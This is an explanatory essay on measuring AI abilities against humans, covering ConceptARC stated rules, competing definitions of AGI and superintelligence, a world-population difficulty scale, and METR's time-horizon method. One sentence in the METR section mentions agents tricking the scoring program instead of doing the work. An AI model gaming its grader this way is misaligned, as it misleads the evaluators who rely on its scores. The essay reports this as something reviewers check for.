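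Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble with counting, not with analogies. When GPT-4 could run code, it converted letters to their positions in the new alphabet and solved the problems about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell objected that nobody needs a letter's position to see which letter comes next. They had checked that the models could name the next letter, and GPT-4 did so every time. Millière and Rathkopf think counting may still explain the gap, because people can look back at the alphabet to keep track of their steps, while the models struggle to count reliably.

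Counting is less likely to explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave GPT-4 and 301 people grids of digits with one entry missing. With the gap in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81.0% right and people got 71.5%. With the gap in a random place, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could still identify where the gap was. Filling the last position may be easier for a language model because the answer continues the text, as in pretraining, in which case the usual layout overstated GPT-4's ability to solve these puzzles.

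These models date from 2022 and 2023. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason before answering, so their figures may not describe current systems.

### The right grid for the wrong reason

Mitchell's group has also studied reasoning models, using puzzles like those in Chollet's ARC. The original puzzles may have been too hard to be useful, so *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced easier ones built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) then tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 of these tasks. Each model had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words.

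The researchers classified a rule as intended if it used the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. They applied the same categories to rules that people had written for the 2023 study. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as arrays of digits that stood for colours and could run Python code. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

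| Test-taker | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell summarises these results as about 70% for the models and about 90% for people. The human figure is 91.1% if the unclassifiable rules are excluded, but it would be 74.0%, hardly more than o3's, if all of those rules had missed the intended concept. That is unlikely, since many were probably just badly written, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. The clearest difference is that o3 and Gemini gave unintended rules about six times as often as people did.

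In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for the examples but produced the wrong grid in the test. People could not have made this mistake, because they never saw the numbers.

In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, although that rule might not be the one it used. But when the researchers repeated 48 of the tasks, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

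Accuracy could also understate the models' abilities. When o3 received pictures instead of digits, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. With digits and no Python, Claude's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

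Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the first version of ARC, replacing the digits with symbols such as & and @. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They did not analyse the rules that newer models stated. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that anyone can download, but it examined the grids and the models' internal workings, not stated rules. Neither study shows what rules GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would give.

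### Should evaluators drop human tests?

Mitchell would keep using tasks designed for people, with better controls. Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests instead. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a model's score as a measure of a human trait until someone shows that the test measures the same thing in people and models. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may not apply to language models, and models may differ from one another in ways that have no human equivalent.

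To build a test specifically for AI, researchers would define a trait on which models differ, write questions for it, try them on a sample of models, and check whether the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. They would have some advantages over psychologists, because they can rerun a test on a model that has no memory of the last attempt, change one detail at a time, and give all the models the same extra training beforehand.

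But Sühr and colleagues list several problems that researchers must solve first. It is unclear whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible characters, and what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Developers also release new models every few months, which leaves little time to study each one. Psychologists began to argue in 1974 that working memory differs from short-term memory, and needed decades of experiments to establish it.

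The case against human tests is strongest for traits like personality, which psychologists define by differences between people. It is weaker for abilities that evaluators can define by the task itself. We can say that a program adds correctly without establishing measurement invariance, but we need it to treat the program's score on an arithmetic test as a sign of the wider abilities that the same score would suggest in a person. Sühr and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for ranking models. Comparing models with people on the same task can also be informative. For example, moving the gap in the digit grids affected GPT-4 but did not lower people's scores.

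### Real ability by an unhuman route

Even an evaluator with good controls can go wrong by assuming that a model has an ability only if it uses the human method. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A model can add if it has learned a general method that works on new sums, even if that method differs from ours. Memorising a table of sums isn't enough. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and would pass most schoolroom tests, but it doesn't include 1,000 + 1.

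The unintended rules in the ConceptARC study vary by this standard. Gemini's rule about colour numbers depends on an arbitrary code, so renumbering the colours would change its results. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack by how thinly its cells were spread, which worked only because the bottom shapes in that puzzle happened to be the sparsest. But Beger and colleagues also list a Gemini rule that treats an area as outside a shape if it connects to the edge of the grid. Few people would describe "outside" that way, but for closed shapes on a plain background the rule works about as generally as the human idea.

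Evaluators can tell these cases apart by changing only what a suspected shortcut depends on. If accuracy collapses, the model was relying on the shortcut. GPT-5.2's results with symbols were mixed. It lost about 14 percentage points but still solved most of the puzzles. Some of that loss could have come from difficulty reading the symbols, so a full test would also need to check whether the model can read the new format, as Lewis and Mitchell did.

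Another approach is to test each rule many times. Mondorf and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of their eight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. The model may have learned partial rules, or it may have known the right rule and made mistakes applying it.

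Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations. Mondorf and colleagues measured how similarly Qwen3.5-27B represented different puzzles. In up to 73.4% of comparisons, it represented puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, more similarly than puzzles that required different ones. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents each operation in a general way, but not that it uses that representation to solve the puzzles. To test whether it does, researchers could shift the model's internal state towards the pattern for removing objects and see whether it starts to remove them.

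## What does “human level” mean for an uneven system?

Even when a test measures the same ability in people and machines, someone has to decide what score counts as human-level and which people the machine has to match. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal opinion "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

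Two recent definitions are precise enough to test a claim that a machine is at human level. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scores a machine out of 100, where 100 means it matches a well-educated adult in every domain. Google DeepMind proposes testing a large sample of adults and reporting what percentage of them the machine outperforms.

### Marks out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It identifies those abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges broad and narrow abilities in a hierarchy. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Someone who does well on one vocabulary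 quiz will usually do well on another, but the quiz predicts results on unfamiliar puzzles less closely. The theory therefore treats knowledge and reasoning as separate broad abilities. Scores on the two still correlate, so the theory places general intelligence above both.

The number of broad abilities depends on the version. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and test ten domains, each worth 10 points.

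| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
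| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The equal weights reward breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's total would have been 52% if they had counted memory storage twice, and 68% if they had left out both memory storage and speed. The weights within a domain also affect the total. In memory retrieval, six points are for producing words and ideas fluently and four are for not making up facts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got four points for fluency and none for not making up facts.

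In *A Definition of AGI*, full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten domains, so many university graduates would probably score lower. The paper also specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

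In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. As of August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores cannot be used to check Huang's statement about Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates the Hendrycks definition highly for specifying which people count. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

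### What the total hides

A system with full marks in eight domains and zero in the other two gets the same total, 80%, as a system that scores 80% in all ten. If the first system's zeros are in the two long-term memory domains, it cannot retain today's instructions until tomorrow or recall a fact it learned last year, while the second does both fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this problem, describing a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage as having a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

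Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to make the total itself reflect such gaps. The method replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, replaces it there. The even system in the example scores 80% for every value of p. The uneven one scores 80% at p = 1, 64% at p = 0.5 and 0% when p is 0 or less.

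Fourati then averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above its total in the table) to 24%.

These lower figures depend on a technical choice. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 16% if that number is a millionth of full marks and about 31% if it is a thousandth, although no memory test could distinguish between scores that low. Fourati also cites GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2 as support, because they were between about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. But the two tests have no common unit, so similar percentages are weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

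Changing how the domains are averaged also doesn't remove the cap on each domain's score. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI systems have done since, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. A system that can prove this gets the same ten points as GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also both have the speed point for reading quickly, so a model that read a thousand times faster would get no more credit for it.

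The cap makes sense if the aim is to test whether a machine has every ability an educated person has. Extra skill at calculus doesn't make up for a missing memory, so it shouldn't bring a machine closer to that standard. But the capped total can't show how far a machine exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Abilities above the cap may matter as much for that prediction as gaps below it.

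### A place among people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out the framework from Google DeepMind. They argue that earlier proposals, including those of Chollet and Hendrycks, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own list of ten faculties draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely:

- Perception and generation cover taking in information and producing speech, text or actions.
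- Attention, learning, memory and reasoning have roughly their everyday meanings.
- Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking.
- Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas.
- Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other faculties.

Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all ten faculties.

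The proposed test has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a model may do badly on one kind of question for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

Second, the evaluators give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to cover the full range of human ability but also to have the knowledge people usually acquire through school. They suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma.

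In the third stage, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles with no overall total, so a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems and report no results for real ones. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

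Under one proposed standard, a system that falls below the human median on any of ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses, which are likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. Most people would fail this standard too. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, so that people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A machine that beats the median on everything is therefore much more consistent across faculties than the median person. This is a higher bar than "human level" suggests, though it may be reasonable for a machine that will do many people's jobs.

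Percentiles are also imprecise near the top. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are in the top 1%, so by chance the score that marks the sample's 99th percentile could easily correspond to anything between about the 98.3rd and the 99.5th percentile in the population. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In a population of a billion, we should also expect about a million people to do better than the best person in a sample of 1,000.

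Systems that beat everyone in the human sample all get the same percentile score, and large gains become hard to see even before then. On a bell curve, an improvement of half a standard deviation moves an average test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 69th. The same improvement moves someone who is already three standard deviations above average from the 99.87th percentile to the 99.98th, a difference that a sample of 1,000 people cannot detect.

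Some abilities can't be scored as a percentile because no person has them. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which lets machines perceive their surroundings by measuring distances with laser light. They expect future versions of their list to include such abilities, but those will need a different kind of score.

### Which people count?

Percentiles and marks out of 100 are only as reliable as the human results behind them. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review of published human baselines by Wei and colleagues found small samples of people who were easy to recruit, tests on which people and models answered different questions, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. Small samples alone can reverse a comparison. If ten people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the true average could be ten points higher or lower than the measured one, so a model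 that seems to be five points ahead of people might be five points behind.

Readers usually cannot tell how serious the problem is. In the audit of image benchmarks that accompanies *HumanVQA*, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline give a numerical score, but hardly any describe the viewing conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

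Researchers who compare AI with humans have to choose between the average person and the best one. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and at least two of them attempted each task. This baseline is demanding, but it tends to rise with the number of people who attempt each task, even if they are all equally skilled. If their results follow a bell curve, the better of two such experts will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above it.

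On some tasks, expert performance is not a useful standard. Companies often test a change to a website by showing the old and new versions to random groups of visitors. For *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people with at least two years' experience of such tests tried to predict the outcomes of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time. A language model that could decline to answer accepted half of the cases and did somewhat better than chance on those. A model can therefore outperform experts on this task and still predict outcomes poorly.

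Asking a group doesn't necessarily help. A majority vote of the fifteen practitioners got only 24 of the 50 cases right. If each had been right 60% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 79% of the time. But they had no individual skill to pool, and they tended to make the same mistakes.

The machine's score involves a similar choice. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, but solved every question at least once in four attempts. Someone who can check the answers and try again may care only whether a model succeeds at least once, while someone who needs to rely on a single answer cares how consistently it succeeds.

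### Tools and organisations

People and machines also have to work under comparable conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, and a test of the model alone may not predict how the whole product performs. They admit that the same reasoning has the odd consequence that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

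Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz then compares how well people and machines search. *TasteVal* addresses this by choosing which part of the work to test. The experts used the same AI model as the machines to write their code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Their scores therefore give some evidence of research judgement, even if some of them were poor programmers.

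The distinction between AGI and superintelligence also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be better than people at many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a more capable individual, but they too exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people. A hospital, for example, employs surgeons, pharmacists and accountants because no one person can do all their jobs.

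For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues choose organisations as the standard. A system qualifies if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. That group is about as large as an entire research field or a large corporation. The system should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. It has to do this on virtually every kind of task that people care about, so a program that excels only at Go or at predicting protein shapes doesn't count. Such a high standard also avoids arguments about whether a million copies of a model are one system or many.

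The standard limits experts to the technology of 2010 because people can do more with better tools. If the standard were today's experts with today's technology, it would rise with every invention, including every new AI system. The experts could even match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

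They also considered a definition without a date, under which a system is superintelligent if a large group of people can add nothing to its performance. They decided against it partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people who use AI well might continue to add something long after machines had overtaken any unaided organisation. Readers might also take it to mean that people had become superfluous, when someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

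Nobody can run the comparison with a large organisation using 2010 technology. With 20,000 experts, a single task would take 200,000 person-years. Unsolved problems are a partial substitute because they show where organised human effort has already failed. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for decades before an AI system produced the proof that Genewein and colleagues mention. But far fewer than 20,000 people were working on that problem, and success in mathematics doesn't establish superiority at running a company or designing a vaccine. The definition helps explain what people mean by superintelligence, but as a test it can at most rule a system out, which takes only one clear failure at something the organisation could do.

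### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to replace the choice of a particular group with a single standard, the population of the world. They give each task a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at the task under exam conditions, and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, each level is ten times as selective as the one before.

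| Share of people who succeed | Level |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| One in 10 | 1 |
| One in 1,000 | 3 |
| One in a million | 6 |
| One person on Earth | about 9.9 |

A system's level then depends on the hardest tasks it can do reliably. Levels distinguish results whose percentiles look almost the same. For example, the 99th percentile is level 2 and the 99.9999th is level 6.

Finding p is difficult because nobody has given these tasks to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues started with published results from five sources and kept only questions that consist entirely of text. PISA tests 15-year-olds around the world, and TIMSS tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science. ICAR is a free collection of reasoning tests for adults, UK Biobank includes a two-minute reasoning test, and ReliabilityBench has 401 questions with human success rates.

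They then asked language models to estimate the success rate of the whole world's population on each question. The model received the question, the correct answer, a description of the test-takers and their success rate, which it had to adjust for differences in age, schooling, health and language. For example, if 60% of 15-year-olds in one country can solve an equation, the model has to allow for adults elsewhere who never learned algebra or have forgotten it.

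To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

On TIMSS, the errors were between 12 and 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so by that measure the language models made the figures worse. Romero and colleagues blame the greater variety of questions and countries, and think better models and data could solve the problem. But the world's population differs from any of these samples more than a sample differs from one of its own subgroups, so the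 errors for the world could be larger, and nobody can check them without a worldwide test.

Small errors in estimating how many people can do a task also change its level much more when the task is hard. If half the world can do a task and the estimate is 53%, the level falls from 0.30 to 0.28. If one person in 1,000 can do it and the estimate is also three percentage points too high, the level falls from 3 to 1.5. School tests contain few questions that only one person in 1,000 can answer, so we have the least evidence at the levels that matter most for comparing advanced AI with people.

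The researchers also found that different abilities need different bases. They used ADeLe, a set of rubrics for rating how much of each ability a question demands, and compared its levels with their estimates of how many people would succeed. For each ability, they fitted a line through the average estimates at each level and calculated that ability's base from the line's slope.

| Ability | Fitted base | What level 3 would mean |
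|---|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | about 32 | One person in 33,000 |
| Attention | about 17 | One in 4,900 |
| Metacognition | about 6.7 | One in 300 |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 | One in 130 |
| Comprehension, spatial reasoning | about 1 | Nearly everyone |

With these bases, a machine at level 3 in attention is far more exceptional by human standards than a machine at level 3 in knowledge. A base near 1 means that higher-rated questions were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other people's minds, higher-rated questions even appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them. After Romero and colleagues made the scales comparable, AI systems came out further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. That result is plausible, but it depends on the same estimates of world success rates.

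Even a perfect estimate of p would measure how rare an ability is, which isn't always the same as how hard it is to acquire. Icelandic has roughly 350,000 speakers, so following a bedtime story in Icelandic would be at about level 4.4, even though small children in Iceland can do it. Rating knowledge separately from reasoning reduces this problem, because the story then counts as a test of specialised knowledge. Some of the problem remains, since some kinds of reasoning are also rare mainly because few people have been trained in them.

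The formula also counts individuals, so it can't measure what people achieve together. No single person could design and build an airliner, so the share who succeed is zero and the level is infinite, yet large companies build airliners every week. For individual work, the highest finite level is about 9.9, which describes a task that only one person alive can do. The formula can't distinguish between two tasks that nobody alive can do, even if one is far harder. Evaluators could define levels 10 and 11 by describing harder tasks, but they would have no human results to check the distance between them.

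## Can the time people need serve as a scale?

The share of people who succeed at a task stops being informative once nobody succeeds, but working time has no upper limit. Time is also easier to measure, because a few skilled people per task can replace a sample of the world's population. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure from METR, the research group that analysed OpenAI's loss figures. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools and take many steps by itself.

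METR had reason to expect that tasks that take people longer would be harder for AI. Such tasks tend to have more steps, and agents seemed to have the skills and knowledge for most single steps but struggled to string many together. On METR's software and reasoning tasks, the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From working time to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish, in 2 hours and 8 hours, while the other two give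 up after 10 hours each. Only the two successful attempts count, so the human time is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

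ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the left-hand side falls each time t doubles. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

If we measure t in hours, an agent with α = 1.8 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2³ = 8 hours. The curve then predicts these success rates:

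| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same agent's 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours, and its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. An agent with the same 50% horizon of 8 hours but a slope of 0.3 would have an 80% horizon of only about 20 minutes, so the 50% horizon alone is a poor guide for anyone who needs reliable work.

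The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Volume alone doesn't make a task more difficult. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

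When an AI succeeds at 50% of tasks of a given length, it often gets the same result each time it tries a particular task. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many AIs. When an AI tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. Rerunning an agent after it fails therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

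### A ceiling at 16 hours

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also gave new horizons for older models, in minutes:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
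|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The models were the same in both versions, but GPT-4's horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the model, so two horizons can be compared only if they were measured on comparable tasks.

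Models soon outgrew the larger set too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, her forecast seemed much too low. METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or almost 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

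The interval is so wide because METR finds the 50% point by seeing where failures begin to outnumber successes. If an agent solves nearly everything, that point lies among the few longest tasks or beyond them, so a handful of results can move it a long way. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

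### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones.

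*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 110 days. The January version gave 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so the new figure fits the recent trend. But to measure longer tasks, METR added some that it had mostly not timed, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

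The update also includes MCI, one of the two capability indices that, according to Techkoll, did not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss.

METR's open-ended tasks test judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models still made some progress. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than usefulness. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

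The earlier tasks all had answers that a program could check. Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on such tasks, so horizons may have grown faster on them than on work where success is hard to define. Researchers still have too few judgment tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR calls them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

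### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR draws its chart on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This spacing is right only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with an item response model, which uses the AIs' successes and failures to estimate their abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. In this model, a task that only the strongest AIs solve has a high difficulty, even if people needed little time for it.

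In an analysis of METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AIs, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI that can just manage 3-minute tasks is therefore almost good enough for 30-minute ones, so a small improvement can multiply its horizon by ten. The next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

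The revised curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight-line assumption did. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch mainly affects how to read the early part of the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where its minutes and hours are wrong.

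Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that any benchmark can show how fast AI is improving, because its scores may only rank systems. For example, a system that made scientific breakthroughs even at a low success rate would transform the world, and raising that rate would matter much less. The time horizon partly answers this objection, because a rise from 4 to 8 hours at least shows which of METR's tasks an agent can now probably complete, but it doesn't show how much that improvement is worth.

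### Whose working time?

METR's human times leave out everyone who failed. In the example of the four people, two finished and two gave up. Together they spent 30 hours, or 15 hours per success, but the task counts as a 4-hour task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The models solve the same tasks, but METR's times understate how hard those tasks are for people.

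The people METR timed also differ a lot in speed. If METR's times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense, because if METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be the same.

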